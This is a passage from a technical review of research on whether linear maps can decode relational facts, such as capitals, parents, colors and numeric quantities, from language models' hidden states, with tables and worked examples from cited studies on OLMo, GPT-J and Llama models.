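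Capital cities limit the inference. A capital also belongs to only one country, so linear maps must sometimes be able to read a specific object from a hidden state. A unique answer makes a relation harder to decode only if the model does not store that answer consistently.

Models' wrong answers fit this account. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* reports that one model, asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, answered "Salomon Menuhin". The surname is correct, but the paper reports finding no publicly known person with that name. Asked who made a camera accessory, a model wrongly named Nike, a real company.

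The paper collected 13,960 such answers, in which a model named a specific object that differed from the one in the dataset. For relations with a higher cosine gain, these answers more often named a real thing of the right kind (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 across four models). But this measure is biased against names, since a model can invent a person more easily than a country. When the paper also controlled for the effective number of objects, a measure of answer range that gives less weight to rare answers, the link between cosine gain and plausible answers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Differences in answer range may therefore account for much of the pattern.

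### Competition among hundreds of names

In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness correlates much more weakly with Rohweder and colleagues' measure of cardinality, the average number of subjects per object, than with the number of distinct objects (0.355 against −0.70). The measure is close to 1 for both capitals and fathers, so it does not capture the difference between the dataset's 24 capitals and 968 fathers.

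Cardinality mattered more once the subjects' hidden states were taken into account. A fitted line predicts a relation's faithfulness from how strongly a subject's state suggests the model's answer before the prompt names any relation. The three worst relations fall far below this line: fathers by 0.38, mothers by 0.30 and chief executives by 0.26. For fathers, the line predicts a faithfulness of about 0.45, but the actual score is 0.07.

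The relations for a name's gender, a person's university and a landmark's continent score 0.24 to 0.29 above the line. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to these relations effectively having few possible answers. Deviations from the line correlate positively with the number of subjects per object (0.60).

The effect is clearer when we pair each of the three failing relations with one whose answers the hidden state suggests about equally strongly. The third column shows this strength as the median rank of the model's answer among all tokens, measured before the prompt names a relation. A lower number means a stronger suggestion.

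| Relation | Distinct objects | Median rank of answer | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person → father | 968 | 5,100 | 0.07 |
| Athlete → position | 14 | 4,400 | 0.61 |
| Person → mother | 962 | 15,000 | 0.07 |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 17,000 | 0.54 |
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 32,000 | 0.05 |
| Country → currency | 23 | 31,000 | 0.40 |

In every pair, the relation with more distinct objects has much lower faithfulness. Having more possible answers could produce such a gap even if the hidden states contained equally good evidence for both relations. Suppose a map gives every answer a random score with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 2 for the right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The right answer then scores highest 92% of the time with two candidates, 62% with 14 and 12% with 968.

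This supports a weaker version of the answer-range conjecture, in which a large range lowers faithfulness by adding competing answers but does not make linear encoding impossible. The calculation overstates the effect for parents because many names share a first token, and the test does not tell those names apart. It also treats the competing answers' scores as independent, but similar names probably get similar scores.

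### Exceptions to a simple rule

Linear maps decode most capitals and most lead singers' bands in both models, so one-to-one relations need not fail. The dataset has few competing answers for these relations, with only 24 capitals and 21 bands. The hidden states also indicate these answers far more strongly than they indicate parents' names. In OLMo-3-7B, the median rank is about 7 for capitals and 31 for bands.

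Relations whose answers are personal names do not always fail. The dataset has 100 superheroes, each with a different secret identity that is usually a person's name, and linear maps decode about half of these identities. This relation has about a tenth as many distinct objects as the father relation, and its median rank in OLMo-3-7B is about 420 instead of 5,100. Either difference could explain its higher score.

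Limiting the number of candidates would help separate the two explanations. If a map for fathers had to rank the right name above only 23 others, it would face about as much competition as the map for capitals. A score that stayed close to chance would show that the map recovers little information about the father. A large improvement would mean that the map recovers information that competition from other names had hidden.

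## Do commonsense and gradable attributes resist linear decoding?

Commonsense relations are not, as a class, hard to decode linearly. In GPT-J, the eight commonsense relations have an average faithfulness of 0.64, against 0.48 for the 26 factual relations. There is much less evidence on attributes that come in degrees, such as size, age and temperature, because the dataset of 47 relations contains very few of them. Studies of numbers show that a linear probe can often read a quantity from a hidden state, but this does not guarantee that a linear map, or the model itself, will produce the right word or numeral.

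### Scores for the eight commonsense relations

The table gives Hernandez and colleagues' results for GPT-J. "Facts tested" is the average number of facts that GPT-J answers correctly, excluding the eight examples used to build the map.

| Relation | Possible answers | Facts tested | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance → phase of matter | 3 | 30 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Object → category | 10 | 53 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
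| Fruit → outside color | 9 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Fruit → inside color | 6 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Word → sentiment | 3 | 47 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Occupation → work location | 24 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Task → type of person | 32 | 18 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Task → tool | 51 | 31 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

Relations with more possible answers tend to score lower here too. The Spearman correlation is about −0.72, almost the same as among the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. These relations also score about the same as factual relations with a similar number of answers. Work locations score 0.55 and currencies (23 answers) score 0.58, while types of person and people's occupations (31 answers) both score 0.49.

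The test for inside color uses ten fruits, so a single fruit changes the score by ten percentage points. The standard deviation over the 24 trials is 0.15 for both color relations. The difference between 0.65 and 0.78 may therefore be noise. The score of 0.63 for sentiment is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing among three answers would score about 0.33.

The weakest relation links tasks to tools. Hernandez and colleagues mention this relation and the one linking companies to their chief executives as cases where GPT-J may compute the answer nonlinearly. But the map does better on tasks, matching GPT-J's answer for 29% of them, compared with 6% of companies. Edits succeed for 76% of tasks and 31% of companies. The 52 tasks in the dataset have 51 different tools, so a map can gain little by repeating a common answer.

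Christ and colleagues report much lower scores for fruit colors, about 0.3 for both relations. They compare the map's answer with the color listed in the dataset, whereas Hernandez and colleagues test only fruits for which GPT-J outputs that color. These are about 10 of 28 fruits for inside color and 12 of 22 for outside color. If a map matched the dataset only where GPT-J does, the faithfulness scores of 0.65 and 0.78 that Hernandez and colleagues report would correspond to accuracies of about 0.24 and 0.41. Most of the disagreement could therefore come from the scoring rule. GPT-J's other answers are not necessarily wrong, since many fruits come in several colors.

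The OLMo-3-7B scores of Rohweder and colleagues provide no check on these results, because they cover only relations whose subjects are named entities.

### What the constant term contributes

The map for a commonsense relation can depend heavily on its constant term b. In Xia and Kalita's multilingual test of the colors of things, the matrix alone (Ws) matched 19% of Llama-7b's answers, the subject state plus the constant (s + b) matched 45%, and the full map matched 70%.

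Xia and Kalita call s + b the bias approximator and conclude that the map for colors is mainly additive. But s + b includes the subject's hidden state s, so its score of 45% doesn't measure the constant b alone, which would give every object the same color.

A constant can be essential without determining the answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and the decoder head has the vectors (1, 1, 0) for "yellow", (−1, 1, 0) for "red" and (0, 0, 1) for "fruit". The state for banana is (1, 0, 3) and the state for cherry is (−1, 0, 3). The matrix W leaves every state unchanged, β is 1, and the constant b is (0.5, 4, 0).

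| Version of the map | Banana | Cherry |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix alone | fruit | fruit |
| Constant alone | yellow | yellow |
| Both | yellow | red |

The constant b raises the scores of all color words, and the subject's hidden state s determines which color scores highest. This could explain the results in Llama-7b. There, s may already favor the right color over other colors, but without b, words that are not colors score higher. The matrix still helps in Llama-7b, since the full map matches 25 percentage points more of the answers than s + b does.

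Rohweder and colleagues found a similar division in OLMo-3-7B, although for other relations. They combined the constant from one relation's map with the subject-dependent part of another's. They tested this on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, so the two answers always differed. The constant for capitals combined with the subject-dependent part for largest cities gave the capital for 12 countries, as many as the original map for capitals. The opposite combination gave the largest city for 8 countries, compared with 12 for the original map for largest cities. For 24 athletes, the constant for playing position combined with the subject-dependent part for sport gave 21 correct positions, two more than the original map for position. In these relations, the constant largely determines which attribute the map decodes.

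A constant can also score highly simply because the model's answers hardly vary, which the collapse score of Valer and colleagues detects:

C = 1 − H(p̄) + meanᵢ H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the model's probability distribution over the allowed answers for subject i, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1. If the distribution is the same for every subject, the two entropy terms cancel and C is 1. If a model chooses between "yellow" and "red" with complete certainty, C is 0 when it gives each answer for half of the subjects and about 0.53 when it answers "yellow" for 90% of them. Applying the same formula to the color relations would show how much variety there is for a map to explain.

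### Colors that depend on context

The dataset lists yellow as the color of a banana, but an unripe banana is green. A map can take this into account only if the information about ripeness is in the hidden state of the word "banana". In the models tested here, that state depends only on the word itself and the text before it. Consider two prompts:

- "This banana is unripe. The color of the banana is"
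- "The color of the banana, which is unripe, is"

In the first prompt, the state of the last "banana" can encode that the banana is unripe. In the second, "unripe" comes too late to affect that state. The model can still answer "green", because attention carries information about the later word to the end of the prompt. But a fixed linear map applied to the state of "banana" must give the same color whether the next words are "which is unripe" or "which is ripe".

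Even when the relevant text comes first, the map's output may not reflect it. When prompts repeated a falsehood, such as Oslo being the capital of England, the maps of Hernandez and colleagues still recovered the usual answer 54% of the time. This is useful for detecting falsehoods, but a color map that behaved the same way would output "yellow" for a banana that the text correctly describes as green. A high faithfulness score on the dataset therefore shows only that the map can decode the color a model gives when the prompt does not describe the particular fruit.

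### Three meanings of "gradable"

Gradable adjectives, such as "hot" and "large", describe properties that come in degrees. Results about them can concern their grammatical forms, their opposites, or how much of the property a thing has. Linear maps have succeeded mainly with the grammatical forms.

In GPT-J, faithfulness is 0.98 for comparatives ("large" to "larger") and 0.93 for superlatives ("large" to "largest"). A map can reach these scores without any information about size. Christ and colleagues found that the map for a word's first letter also works well for superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective. Xia and Kalita's results also suggest copying for nouns formed from adjectives, such as "happiness" from "happy". When they used the matrix alone at one fixed layer of GPT-J, the top prediction was the bare stem for 35 of 48 words and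 the correct form for only 7.

The map for opposites has a faithfulness of 0.69. This is high for a relation with 95 possible answers, each starting with a different token in GPT-J. A linear map could produce opposites by reversing a degree. If "hot" and "cold" had the states (1, 2) and (1, −2), where the first number stands for temperature and the second for degree, a matrix that changes the sign of the second number would turn each state into the other. The score does not show whether GPT-J works this way.

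Xia and Kalita's collection has a separate list of gradable antonyms, which could have provided a more specific test. They left out this list and the one for comparatives because of preprocessing problems.

Almost none of the 47 relations in the dataset concern the degree to which a thing has a property. The closest example links occupations to an age, such as "young" for interns. It has only two possible answers, and its faithfulness of 0.68 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Hernandez and colleagues list numerical and physical relations among those they did not explore. Christ and colleagues added relations about age, but these have different kinds of answers, including the name of a young animal ("lamb" for sheep) and a famous person's age at death, which may be why the map for one relation did not work on the others.

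### Reading quantities from hidden states

Research on quantities mostly looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a number increases. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama-2-13B for the birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude or longitude of well-known people or places, using 1,000 for each property. They then used partial least squares regression to find the few directions in the hidden states that best predict the model's answers.

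The regressions explained at least 79% of the variance in the answers for every property except elevation, where they explained 43%. For birth years, seven directions were enough to explain 91%. The unexplained 9% still corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the birth years had a standard deviation of 100 years, the error would be about 30 years, so the regression could usually identify roughly when a person was born but rarely the exact year.

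Heinzerling and Inui also moved hidden states along these directions and recorded how the answers changed. Llama-2-13B originally gave 1902 as Karl Popper's year of birth. Increasingly large steps along the main birth-year direction changed the answer to 1929, 1932 and then 1941. Steps in the opposite direction changed it to 1887 and later to 1619, but the largest steps raised it to 1815. For the town of Zittau's population, the answer jumped from 40,000 to 10 million after one small step and eventually reached 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that numbers common in the training data, such as the population of the world, may cause some of these jumps. They call the representations monotonic because larger steps tend to produce larger numbers, though not in proportion to step size.

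Properties that are easier to decode linearly are not always easier to edit. Elevation had the poorest regression fit, but the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the model's answer was 0.88 for elevation and 0.65 for population. Editing along one property's direction also changed other properties. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. Some overlap is reasonable, since people born later usually die later, but part of a birth-year direction may represent larger numbers in general.

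More recent papers disagree about the scale on which models represent numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that the scale is logarithmic overall but close to linear over short ranges, which would explain why linear probes work. In its measurements, the logarithm of a number explains 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances between number representations, while the number of digits explains 8% to 15%. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 1,000 and 1,001 is about a tenth of the gap between 100 and 101, so large numbers are harder to tell apart from their neighbors.

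### From a quantity to the right word or number

A probe can decode a quantity that the model fails to use in its answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to pick the larger of two numbers, one of them in scientific notation (for example, 5.7 × 10² and 580). They also trained linear classifiers to predict the right answer from the models' hidden states. In seven open models with seven to eight billion parameters, the classifiers were right for 94% to 99% of new pairs, but the models' own answers were right for only 50% to 70%. The same models made no mistakes when both numbers used the same notation.

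Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the information may appear too late in the network for the model to use it. For numbers in scientific notation, the most accurate probes use layers near the top, where few layers remain to act on the result. But ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average answer accuracy from 57% to 92%, and fine-tuning that also rewarded a good probe raised it to 95%. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 94% without any fine-tuning.

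Precision is another limit. In Mistral-7B, a probe for the size of a single number had a median error of about 2.3% on artificial prompts. For a number near 570, that is about 13, more than the difference between 570 and 580. The error rose to about 19% on text from scientific papers.

A linear map can also produce the wrong word even when it encodes the quantity exactly. Suppose a number q represents temperature, and the decoder head gives "cold" a score of −q, "hot" a score of q and "warm" a score of 0. "Warm" can have the top score only if q is exactly 0, because otherwise one of the other words has a positive score. A constant term can correct this by raising the score of "warm" to 0.5.

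| Thing | q | Without constant | With constant | With constant, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | −0.8 | cold | cold | cold |
| Bath water | 0.2 | hot | warm | hot |
| Boiling soup | 0.8 | hot | hot | hot |

A probe could read q perfectly in all these cases. With β = 5, the map multiplies q by five but leaves the constant unchanged, so bath water becomes "hot" again. A scale factor that works for words at the extremes can therefore be too large for words in the middle.

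Numerals pose a stricter problem when the first token is a single digit. If a map receives only a quantity q, the score of each token t is a straight line, aₜ + cₜq. A token that has the highest score at two values of q therefore also has the highest score everywhere between them. For towns with 150,000, 500,000 and 1,500,000 inhabitants, a map that correctly starts the smallest and largest numbers with "1" must also start the middle one with "1", although the correct digit is "5". Using the logarithm of the population does not help, because the three towns stay in the same order.

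Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a model can avoid this problem by storing the digits separately. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* cites Levy and Geva (2025), who found that models represent each digit as a position on a circle. A linear map could then decode the first digit as "1" for both 150,000 and 1,500,000 but not for 500,000. The Weber's Law paper also finds evidence of digit structure in its own measurements, although overall size accounts for more of the variation.

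## Do linear maps fail for rarely mentioned entities?

Linear maps tend to work worse for relations whose subjects and objects rarely appear together in the training text. There is much less evidence, mainly from 22 countries, that rare facts fail within a relation that a linear map otherwise decodes well. Some training experiments control how often a model sees a fact, but they test recall rather than linear maps.

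### Counting facts in the training text

Merullo and colleagues compared the quality of linear maps with co-occurrence counts, which record how often a subject and its object appear together. They used OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, both trained on the public corpus Dolma, and GPT-J, trained on the Pile. They started with 25 factual relations and dropped the one between landmarks and continents, because 74% of its answers are "Antarctica".

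The OLMo models train on token sequences of a fixed length, and a co-occurrence is any sequence that contains both names, whether or not it states the fact. The researchers could reconstruct the order of the training data, so they knew which sequences each model had trained on by each of eight checkpoints (saved copies of the model), from 41 billion tokens to two trillion. For GPT-J, they could only count whole documents containing both names in the full corpus. The two counts are closely correlated on OLMo's data (r = 0.99).

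The maps were judged mainly by causality, because faithfulness can be misleadingly high at early checkpoints, when a model often gives the same answer for every subject.

In the OLMo models, causality has a correlation of 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count of a relation's pairs. The correlation is 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. Above a certain co-occurrence count, causality averages more than 0.9:

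| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

These thresholds apply throughout training. OLMo-7B's first checkpoint comes after about a fiftieth of the data, so a pair that appears at a steady rate needs about 50,000 co-occurrences in the full corpus to reach 1,000 by then. Relations that were frequent enough usually had good maps even at that checkpoint, which suggests that exposure to the facts matters more than total training.

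Some relations below the threshold have good linear maps, so a low count does not guarantee failure. The threshold is higher for the smaller OLMo model than for the larger one, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

### Weaker correlations in OLMo-3-7B

Rohweder and colleagues ran a similar comparison on OLMo-3-7B, measuring faithfulness instead of causality. They counted the documents that contain both names, however far apart, in the model's three published training mixes.

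| Frequency | Causality, OLMo (Pearson) | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.457 |
| Object | 0.59 | 0.571 |
| Subject | 0.66 | 0.138 |

Co-occurrence is the best of the three predictors in the older models, but object frequency is best in OLMo-3-7B. The order in OLMo-3-7B is uncertain because there are only 28 relations. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.1 to 0.7 for co-occurrence and 0.25 to 0.8 for object frequency. The correlation with subject frequency is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.48).

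The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. The names of countries, languages and sports are common words, and relations with these kinds of objects usually have few possible answers. A map can score higher on faithfulness by repeating the most common answer, but not on causality, which requires an edit to change the model's answer to a chosen object. Object frequency may therefore predict faithfulness partly because common objects tend to belong to relations with few possible answers.

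The model's general tendency to predict common tokens does not explain the result. Rohweder and colleagues measured the probability the model assigns to each answer's first token after ten generic openings, and this probability correlated with faithfulness at only −0.111.

The four relations about countries show why subject frequency predicts so little. They cover largely the same countries, yet faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B ranges from 0.40 for currencies to 1.00 for languages, so how often people write about a country cannot account for the differences.

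### Stars and their constellations

A model can know rare facts that a linear map does not capture. OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt includes five examples, but causality for this relation is only 44%. A star and its constellation co-occur about 21 times on average, far below the threshold of 1,000. Only one other relation of the 24, between products and their makers, has accuracy far above its causality, and it is also infrequent.

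Twenty-one exposures may be enough for a model to recall a fact. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) inserted invented biographies into natural training text and found that models rarely learned facts they saw eight times or fewer, and that recall rose between about 10 and 100 exposures. If similar numbers hold for OLMo-7B, it can recall facts over a wide range of frequencies at which a relation does not reliably have a good linear map.

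The count for stars may also be too low. The dataset includes names such as "rho01 Cnc", in which "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer. A model could learn the abbreviation from other stars and answer correctly for a star it has hardly seen. Names such as "Arcturus" contain no such clue. The relation may combine a rule about abbreviations with a list of separate facts, and a single linear map may not fit both. This explanation is untested.

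Edits often fail for this rare relation, but stars do better on faithfulness and cosine gain, so the case does not show that the relation's hidden states lack linear structure.

### Rare facts within a relation

The correlations so far compare whole relations, so they do not show which facts within a relation fail. For example, if one of a relation's ten pairs co-occurs 10,000 times and the other nine co-occur 20 times each, the average is 1,018. That is above OLMo-7B's threshold, although nine of the ten facts are rare. A linear map for this relation might decode all ten facts or only the common one.

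The most direct evidence comes from Rohweder and colleagues, who tested the maps for capitals and largest cities on 22 countries. Nine were in the original dataset, and the researchers added the other 13, which they describe as rarer in text. OLMo-3-7B correctly named both cities for all 22, so every error below is a failure of the map.

| Relation | Nine original countries | 13 added countries |
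|---|---|---|
| Capital | 7 correct | 5 correct |
| Largest city | 7 correct | 5 correct |

The difference is large, but the sample is small. If 12 successes were assigned at random to 22 countries, the original nine would get seven or more about 8% of the time. The second row adds little independent evidence because it covers the same countries. The researchers also chose β = 3 after looking at results for 12 countries, seven of which are in this test, so the setting may favor those seven. They give no counts for individual countries, and some of the added ones, such as Switzerland, are not obscure.

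The map wrongly repeats the country's name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam. It gives Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland, though Geneva is neither the capital nor the largest city. In other cases it produces a meaningless token.

One possible cause is that the hidden state of a rarely mentioned country contains a weaker signal for the right capital. Suppose a map gives Paris a constant score of 1 and gives the right capital a score of 3k, where k is the strength of the signal. At k = 0.5 the right capital has the higher score, 1.5, but at k = 0.2 it scores only 0.6 and the map's output is "Paris". The model's own layers are nonlinear and could amplify the weak signal enough to produce the right answer, whereas a linear map multiplies every country's signal by the same factor.

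Weaker signals have some indirect support. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites evidence that frequent entities have hidden states with larger norms (lengths). In LLaMA-3-8B, it found that a type of wrong answer associated with smaller norms accounts for 94% of cases among the least popular subjects and 34% among the most popular. But the model itself is wrong in these cases, unlike for the 22 countries.

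Language models also make errors like the map's answer of "Paris". According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers name an entity more popular than the correct one, and about 20% to 40% name one that co-occurs with the subject more often than the correct answer does. The map seems to make this kind of error even when the model avoids it.

Invented subjects are an extreme case, because the training text should contain no facts about them. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* asked four models about such subjects in 15 relations, with 200 questions for each. One model placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. Models more often answered instead of declining when the relation had a higher cosine gain (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). The paper suggests that linear structure makes it easy to produce a plausible object without knowledge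 of the subject. If so, a map applied to a little-known subject may produce a typical answer for the relation instead of the right one.

Another experiment by Merullo and colleagues shows that how well a linear map works depends on more than how often the object occurs in the training text. They trained a statistical model to estimate that frequency from measures of how well the map works. For relations left out of the model's training, about 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in the Pile, but the model estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Diana is the mother in both facts, so the difference must come from something about the sons or their hidden states. Estimates of how often a subject and object occur together were barely better than guessing the average.

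The mother relation would allow a larger test. Its objects range from Diana to Will Smith's mother, Caroline Bright, who appears 48 times in the Pile. Comparing the map's success on frequent and rare pairs would show whether frequency matters when the relation and the type of answer stay the same.

### Mistaken identity

A map can also fail on an obscure subject because the model takes the name to mean something else. Rohweder and colleagues call this reference competition. They found examples by checking which tokens a subject's hidden state suggests before the prompt names a relation:

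- The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token is "whistlebl". A law firm called Thommessen is known for digital whistleblowing services.
- For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens include "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.
- For the star rho01 Cnc, the suggestions include "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

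In these cases a linear map might decode the hidden state correctly and still give the wrong answer, because the state represents another entity. This is especially likely for rare entities, since they are more likely to share a name with a more famous person or thing. Mistaken identity would therefore produce much the same link between rarity and failure as a weak signal would.

Models can separate entities with the same name when the text makes clear which one it means. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well hidden states distinguish such entities. In Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, where the country of Georgia and the US state formed clearly separate groups. But they entered each sentence twice and took the hidden state from the second mention, so it could include information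 from the whole sentence. In tests of linear maps, the text before a subject usually consists of examples about other subjects, and these may not make clear which Thommessen the question means.

Such cases probably affect the OLMo-3-7B scores more than the GPT-J scores, which cover only facts that the model answers correctly. Mistaken identity probably does not explain the country errors, because Kazakhstan and Vietnam are unambiguous names and the model had learned their cities. For people and stars, putting a description before the name, such as "the Norwegian actor", would be a simple check. If the map then succeeded, it probably failed at first because the model had not identified the person or star.

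### Accuracy and answer type

Models also recall frequent facts most accurately. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, from early in training onward, a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether OLMo recalls it. Frequency might therefore be linked to the success of linear maps only because both are linked to the model's accuracy.

A partial correlation tests this by removing the part of a relationship that a third variable accounts for. For causality C, frequency F and accuracy A, it is

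r(C, F | A) = [r(C, F) − r(C, A) · r(F, A)] / √{[1 − r(C, A)²] · [1 − r(F, A)²]}

Merullo and colleagues report that in OLMo-7B, causality has a correlation of 0.82 with frequency and 0.74 with accuracy. The partial correlation between causality and frequency, controlling for accuracy, is therefore at least 0.52, whatever the correlation between frequency and accuracy. So accuracy as they measured it cannot explain the whole association.

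Linearity may itself raise accuracy. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* speculates that models can learn linear relations from fewer examples because the facts share a common structure. If so, controlling for accuracy would remove part of what the comparison is meant to measure.

Answer type is harder to rule out as an explanation. Relations whose answers are countries or languages have few possible objects, most of them frequently mentioned, while relations whose answers are the parents of minor celebrities have many, most of them rarely mentioned. In OLMo-3-7B, the number of distinct objects correlates with faithfulness at about −0.70, more strongly than any frequency measure does. Neither Merullo and colleagues nor Rohweder and colleagues report the effect of frequency with the number of objects held constant.

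Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, trained linear classifiers to read a relation's answers from subjects' hidden states, for 70 relations in 11 models. They then fine-tuned each model on arbitrary new labels, such as "crab" for places in Europe, and tested whether it gave the right labels to subjects left out of the fine-tuning. The correlation between linear readability and success on this task was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of subjects and subject frequency together.

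Linear readability is therefore not just a by-product of these four properties, but the study does not show what causes it. The study also excludes the relations with the worst maps, because it used only answers shared by at least five subjects, which rules out most parents and chief executives.

The counts are another source of error because both frequency studies search for names as strings of text. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) instead links mentions in Wikipedia to specific entities, so "Buffalo" counts toward the city or the football team depending on which is meant. As more passages were retrieved for each entity, at least 97% of the results from this method remained correct, but the share fell to 84% for a search by exact name and 27% for one that also included aliases. String searches probably miscount ambiguous names most.

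### What a controlled experiment could show

Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions, because that would require training models again on altered data, which is expensive. Researchers have run smaller experiments of this kind for recall. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on synthetic statements that shared most of their tokens but had different endings. One ending was between 2 and 100 times as frequent as the other. The rate R at which models wrongly gave the more frequent ending, relative to how often they gave it correctly, rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio P:

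R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate. This suggests that both a fact's absolute count and its frequency relative to competing facts matter. Zhang and colleagues did not fit linear maps, so whether the same holds for linear maps remains open.

Existing sets of models would make such a test easier. Gottesman and colleagues released 12 models with up to one billion parameters, about 4,000 checkpoints, and a record of which entities appear at each training step. They found that the co-occurrence of two entities predicts recall better than the popularity of either one. Frequency did not fully explain recall, since the largest model learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times.

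Fitting linear maps at these checkpoints would show whether a map improves as its facts accumulate. But the models answer only about 7% of questions correctly on PopQA, a benchmark dominated by rare facts, which would leave few rare facts to test. The *Hubble* (2025) models have up to eight billion parameters, and some of them were trained on deliberately inserted text whose timing and wording varied.

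An experiment on linear maps could add an invented relation to the training data, such as the employers of fictional people. Each person would have a distinctive name to prevent mistaken identity, and the set of employers would be the same in both training sets. In one set, every fact would appear 50 times. In the other, most facts would appear 5,000 times and a few only 50 times. Researchers would then train a model on each set, fit a linear map in each model, and compare how well the two maps decode facts that appeared 50 times, counting only those the model recalls.

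If the map worked for these facts only in the second model, the frequent facts would have created a format that the rare ones share. If it failed in both, each fact would itself need to appear often enough in training. If it worked in both, the correlations in real training data would probably reflect something else, such as the type or number of possible answers.

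## Is the answer already in the subject's representation, or added in later layers?

By the middle layers of a language model, the subject's hidden state usually contains everything the model still needs from the subject to give the answer. But the model may also use information that reaches the end of the prompt without passing through that state. A linear relational embedding uses only the subject's hidden state at one layer, so it can fail because later layers have yet to add the answer, or because part of the answer has bypassed that state. The second kind of failure can happen even if every step of the model's computation is linear.

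### Three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divide the recall of a fact into three stages. First, early multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) enrich the state of the subject's last token. Next, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads carry the answer from the subject to the last token. (An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which copies its own kind of information between tokens.)

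Researchers tested about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 answers correctly and about as many for GPT-J. To find out at which layers information reaches the last token, they stopped that token from attending to certain other tokens over a few consecutive layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came at earlier layers, whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

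Applying the decoder head to the subject's state gives each token a score. The attributes rate, which measures enrichment, is the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This rate rises through the layers to almost 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced it by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

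For 68% of the facts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer sent the last token an update whose top-scoring token was the answer. The MLPs did so for 31%. When attention produced the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, so attention does more than copy the state's top token. Some of the knowledge may be in the heads themselves, since in 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. An answer can therefore depend on both what the subject's state contains and what a later layer adds.

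The third stage suits a linear map. Leaving aside layer normalization, a head that attends to the subject with weight α contributes

α · W_h · s

where W_h is a fixed matrix. If α is about the same for every subject, this contribution is linear in s. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe these matrices as linear decoding maps that occur in the model itself. A map that starts after enrichment mainly has to imitate such heads, whereas a map that starts earlier also has to imitate nonlinear MLPs.

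### Answers with several contributions

Chughtai and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b adds up several partial answers. A transformer's final state is the sum of its components' outputs, so the researchers could calculate how much each component raises the score of each token. They describe four kinds of contribution for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of".

| Component | Source of information | Tokens it favors |
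|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Colosseum | Facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome |
| Relation heads | "country of" | Many countries, such as Italy and Spain |
| Mixed heads | Both | Italy, and other countries to a lesser extent |
| MLPs at the last token | Mostly the relation | Many countries |

"Italy" scores highest because all four mechanisms raise its score. Subject heads favor the same facts regardless of the question. One of them raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the correct answer is a country. The dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens.

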